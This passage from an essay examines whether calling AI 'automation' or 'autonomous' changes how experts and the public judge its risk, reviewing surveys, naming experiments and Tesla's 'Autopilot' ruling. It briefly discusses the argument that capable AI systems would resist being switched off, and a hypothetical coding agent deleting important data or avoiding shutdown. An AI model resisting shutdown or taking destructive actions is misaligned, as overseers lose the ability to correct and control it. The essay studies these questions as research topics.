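When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that language models have no "intrinsic motivations or objectives". This person seems to mean goal autonomy. But if intelligence and operational autonomy are also separate, a company can choose to let a very intelligent system act alone, so their separation offers little reassurance. Another respondent, who called AI a tool and doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI, still worried about people using them where they do not belong, for example to control a vehicle directly.

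### Explanations and persuasion

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In his survey, 63 percent of experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Of those less familiar with it, 41 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 29 percent of those who knew it better. Learning about the idea may have changed some minds, but people already worried about AI would also have had more reason to read about it.

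Field tried to test persuasion by randomly assigning each participant one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk. Afterwards, people were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the readings had similar effects. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so Field could have detected only large differences. No two readings differed only in how they defined AI, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of a definition.

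Vael Gates had longer conversations with 97 researchers in February and March 2022, according to the project page, *Interviews*. Of these, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked them about the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were split on both.

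Those who rejected the off-switch argument most often said that designers would not give a system an objective that created such an incentive, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. These answers are about design and oversight, and do not depend on whether AI counts as automation. They amount to step 3 of the better reassuring argument, or a reason to think that the mistakes will not arise.

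Definitions may still have affected the interviews. Gates used "AGI" loosely, and 22 percent of the researchers thought humanity would never develop it, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it. Some researchers may have had a more demanding idea of AGI than others. Researchers who accepted the two arguments about danger were quite likely to expect AGI, but those who expected AGI did not accept the arguments as reliably, so believing that a very capable machine is possible does not settle whether it would be dangerous.

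Five or six months later, 51 percent of the participants Gates's team followed up with reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Field's readings had much less effect, perhaps because an interviewer can answer a person's own objections. But Gates relied on self-reports and had no comparison group. The studies also overlap, because Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts and based his statements on the most common ones.

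The form of a question can also affect researchers' answers. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Existential threats were not their main concern. This is consistent with Field's figure of 77 percent, because a researcher can worry most about fake news and still agree, when asked directly, that colleagues should be concerned about catastrophes.

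### Experiments that change the name

Surveys of experts can only show which beliefs are correlated. To test whether a system's name changes how people judge its risk, researchers can describe the same system under different names and randomly assign each participant to see one of them.

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the term used for a system changes how members of the public, most of them British, judge it. In one experiment, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, such as "computer program", "automated system" and "artificial intelligence", with no other information. People rated "artificial intelligence" as less controllable by humans than a "computer program", a "computer" or a "robot". They were also more likely to attribute human characteristics such as intentions to it than to most of the other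 terms, including "automated system".

This gives Bender some support, since "automation" seems to suggest less of a mind than "AI". But Langer and colleagues do not report that people found an "automated system" more controllable. The choice of term explained about 14 percent of the variation in ratings of controllability, and the same share in ratings of human characteristics. It made no clear difference to how people rated the system's ability compared with a person's at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

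The other experiment, with 622 participants, is more relevant to autonomy because everyone who read about a machine was told that it made its decision "autonomously without human intervention". Only the machine's name and job varied. It either assigned a factory worker to check a machine part or judged a call-centre worker from recordings of his calls. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". They also considered the algorithm and the statistical model fairer, though a longer questionnaire about the fairness of the procedure found no effect of the name.

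So a name can change people's opinion of a system even when they know that it acts without approval, but the effect depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any machine for judging the worker and the worst for assigning the task. People trusted the machines more to assign work than to judge it, whatever the name. Participants knew almost nothing else about these systems. An engineer with a year of records from a real agent would have less reason to be influenced by its name.

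*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a similar experiment with the names of driving systems. In a 2018 telephone survey, interviewers asked 2,005 American drivers what it was safe to do while using a system, giving each driver two of five names at random and no description. All five names belonged to level 2 systems, which need constant supervision.

Drivers were most likely to consider each activity in the survey safe when the system was called "Autopilot", Tesla's name. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2019) reports that 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought they could take a nap, compared with 3 percent for the others. The interviewers did not mention Tesla, but many drivers had probably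 heard of Autopilot, so part of the effect may come from the company's reputation rather than the word.

Jeremiah Singer and James Jenness avoided that problem in a later experiment by inventing the names, and they also observed how people drove. AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes how they trained 90 drivers to use the same Cadillac system. For half the drivers, they called it "AutonoDrive" and emphasised its abilities and convenience. For the others, they called it "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility.

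On a 31-mile motorway drive, the AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals for longer. When the system switched off unexpectedly, they were more likely to take five seconds or more to respond. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 134 metres in that time. Before the drive, the group was also more likely to believe that the system would react to a construction worker in the road, although both sets of training materials said it would not. Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some increased.

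Singer and Jenness changed the name and the emphasis together, so nobody can tell how much the name contributed. But the study shows that a flattering description with nothing false in it can change what people do with a machine.

In these driving studies, names that suggested more autonomy made people less careful, but people who speak of autonomous agents in arguments about AI are usually trying to make others more careful. Drivers seem to take autonomy to mean competence, while people who fear a takeover take it to mean having independent aims. There may therefore be no word for AI that helps everyone judge its risk more accurately.

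### What became of the name "Autopilot"

In November 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had also advertised that its system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A judge later found that the names broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which the judge placed "Autopilot" in a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

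The DMV adopted the judge's findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" or lose its licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. It had already changed the other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and so kept its licence (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Gizmodo's *Tesla Relents, Reportedly Stops Using the Term 'Autopilot' in California* adds that Tesla had moved a month earlier to stop including Autopilot as standard equipment, which pushed customers towards its more advanced subscription.

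Tesla nevertheless went to court that February to overturn the decision and regain the use of both names. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". That may be a good legal defence, but it is weaker as an account of how people form beliefs. The drivers in the AAA Foundation's study also received accurate statements about what their system could not do, and many still overestimated it.

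### Do beliefs about risk come from definitions?

The experiments show that names can affect the opinions of people who know little about a system, but not that Chollet or Byrnes derived his view of AI risk from a definition. Byrnes thinks catastrophe is likely even though he thinks current language models lack open-ended learning. Chollet changed his mind about whether AI could adapt to new problems but did not withdraw his conclusion about a takeover. Their beliefs about risk must depend on more than how they classify present systems.

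Sometimes people start with a concern and choose words to suit it. Bender recommends "automation" because it directs attention to the companies responsible. Choosing a word for its practical effects is not dishonest, but someone who does so cannot then use the word as independent evidence about the danger.

People's work could also shape both beliefs. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this might produce a correlation like Field's. Imagine 50 industry engineers, of whom 80 percent regard AI as a tool and 80 percent think its risks are overstated, and 50 safety researchers, of whom only 20 percent hold each belief. Suppose that within each group the two beliefs have nothing to do with each other. Of the 50 people who regard AI as a tool, 40 are engineers and 10 are safety researchers, so the number who think the risks are overstated is

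0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34

That is 68 percent, compared with 32 percent of the 50 who do not regard AI as a tool. The correlation in the whole sample is 0.36, well above the 0.25 that Field required, although neither belief affects the other. Field's sample was mostly academic, so differences between occupations probably do not explain all of his results. But universities also contain different research communities, whose members learn both their vocabulary and their worries from colleagues.

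Researchers could test the effect of definitions by giving experts an accurate description of the overnight coding agent, including its fixed weights, its notes file and its freedom to run commands. The description would call it "automation software" for half the experts and an "autonomous agent" for the other half. Each expert would estimate the chance that it will delete something important within a year, and the chance that it will try to avoid being switched off. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would come from the name. If 40 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other expected a serious accident, researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At Field's response rate, they would have to email about 7,700 experts.

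They could test the reverse effect by describing the agent without naming it and varying the outcome of one mistake. Half the participants would read that it deleted a folder of duplicates, and half would read that the same command destroyed the only copy of a hospital's records. If the second group were more likely to call the agent autonomous, beliefs about harm would be affecting the classification, because the agent did the same thing in both stories.

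The effects of work and training are harder to isolate because people choose jobs that suit their beliefs. A safety fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could admit them by lottery, then survey them all a year later. If those admitted had changed both their definitions and their risk estimates more than those turned away, the programme would be the likely cause. Following the same people over several years would also show whether definitions or risk estimates usually change first, although the first change might not cause the second, because a new job could change both at different speeds.

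A simpler study would show how much of the disagreement is about words. Researchers could ask experts whether a particular system is autonomous, and then whether it acts without approval, learns in use, sets its own goals or could run without people. They would also ask whether its operators would notice and stop a serious mistake in time. Two experts who answer all but the first question the same way disagree only about the word "autonomous". If they agree about how the system works but not about whether its operators would stop a mistake in time, they should be arguing about monitoring, and a shared definition of autonomy would not help them.
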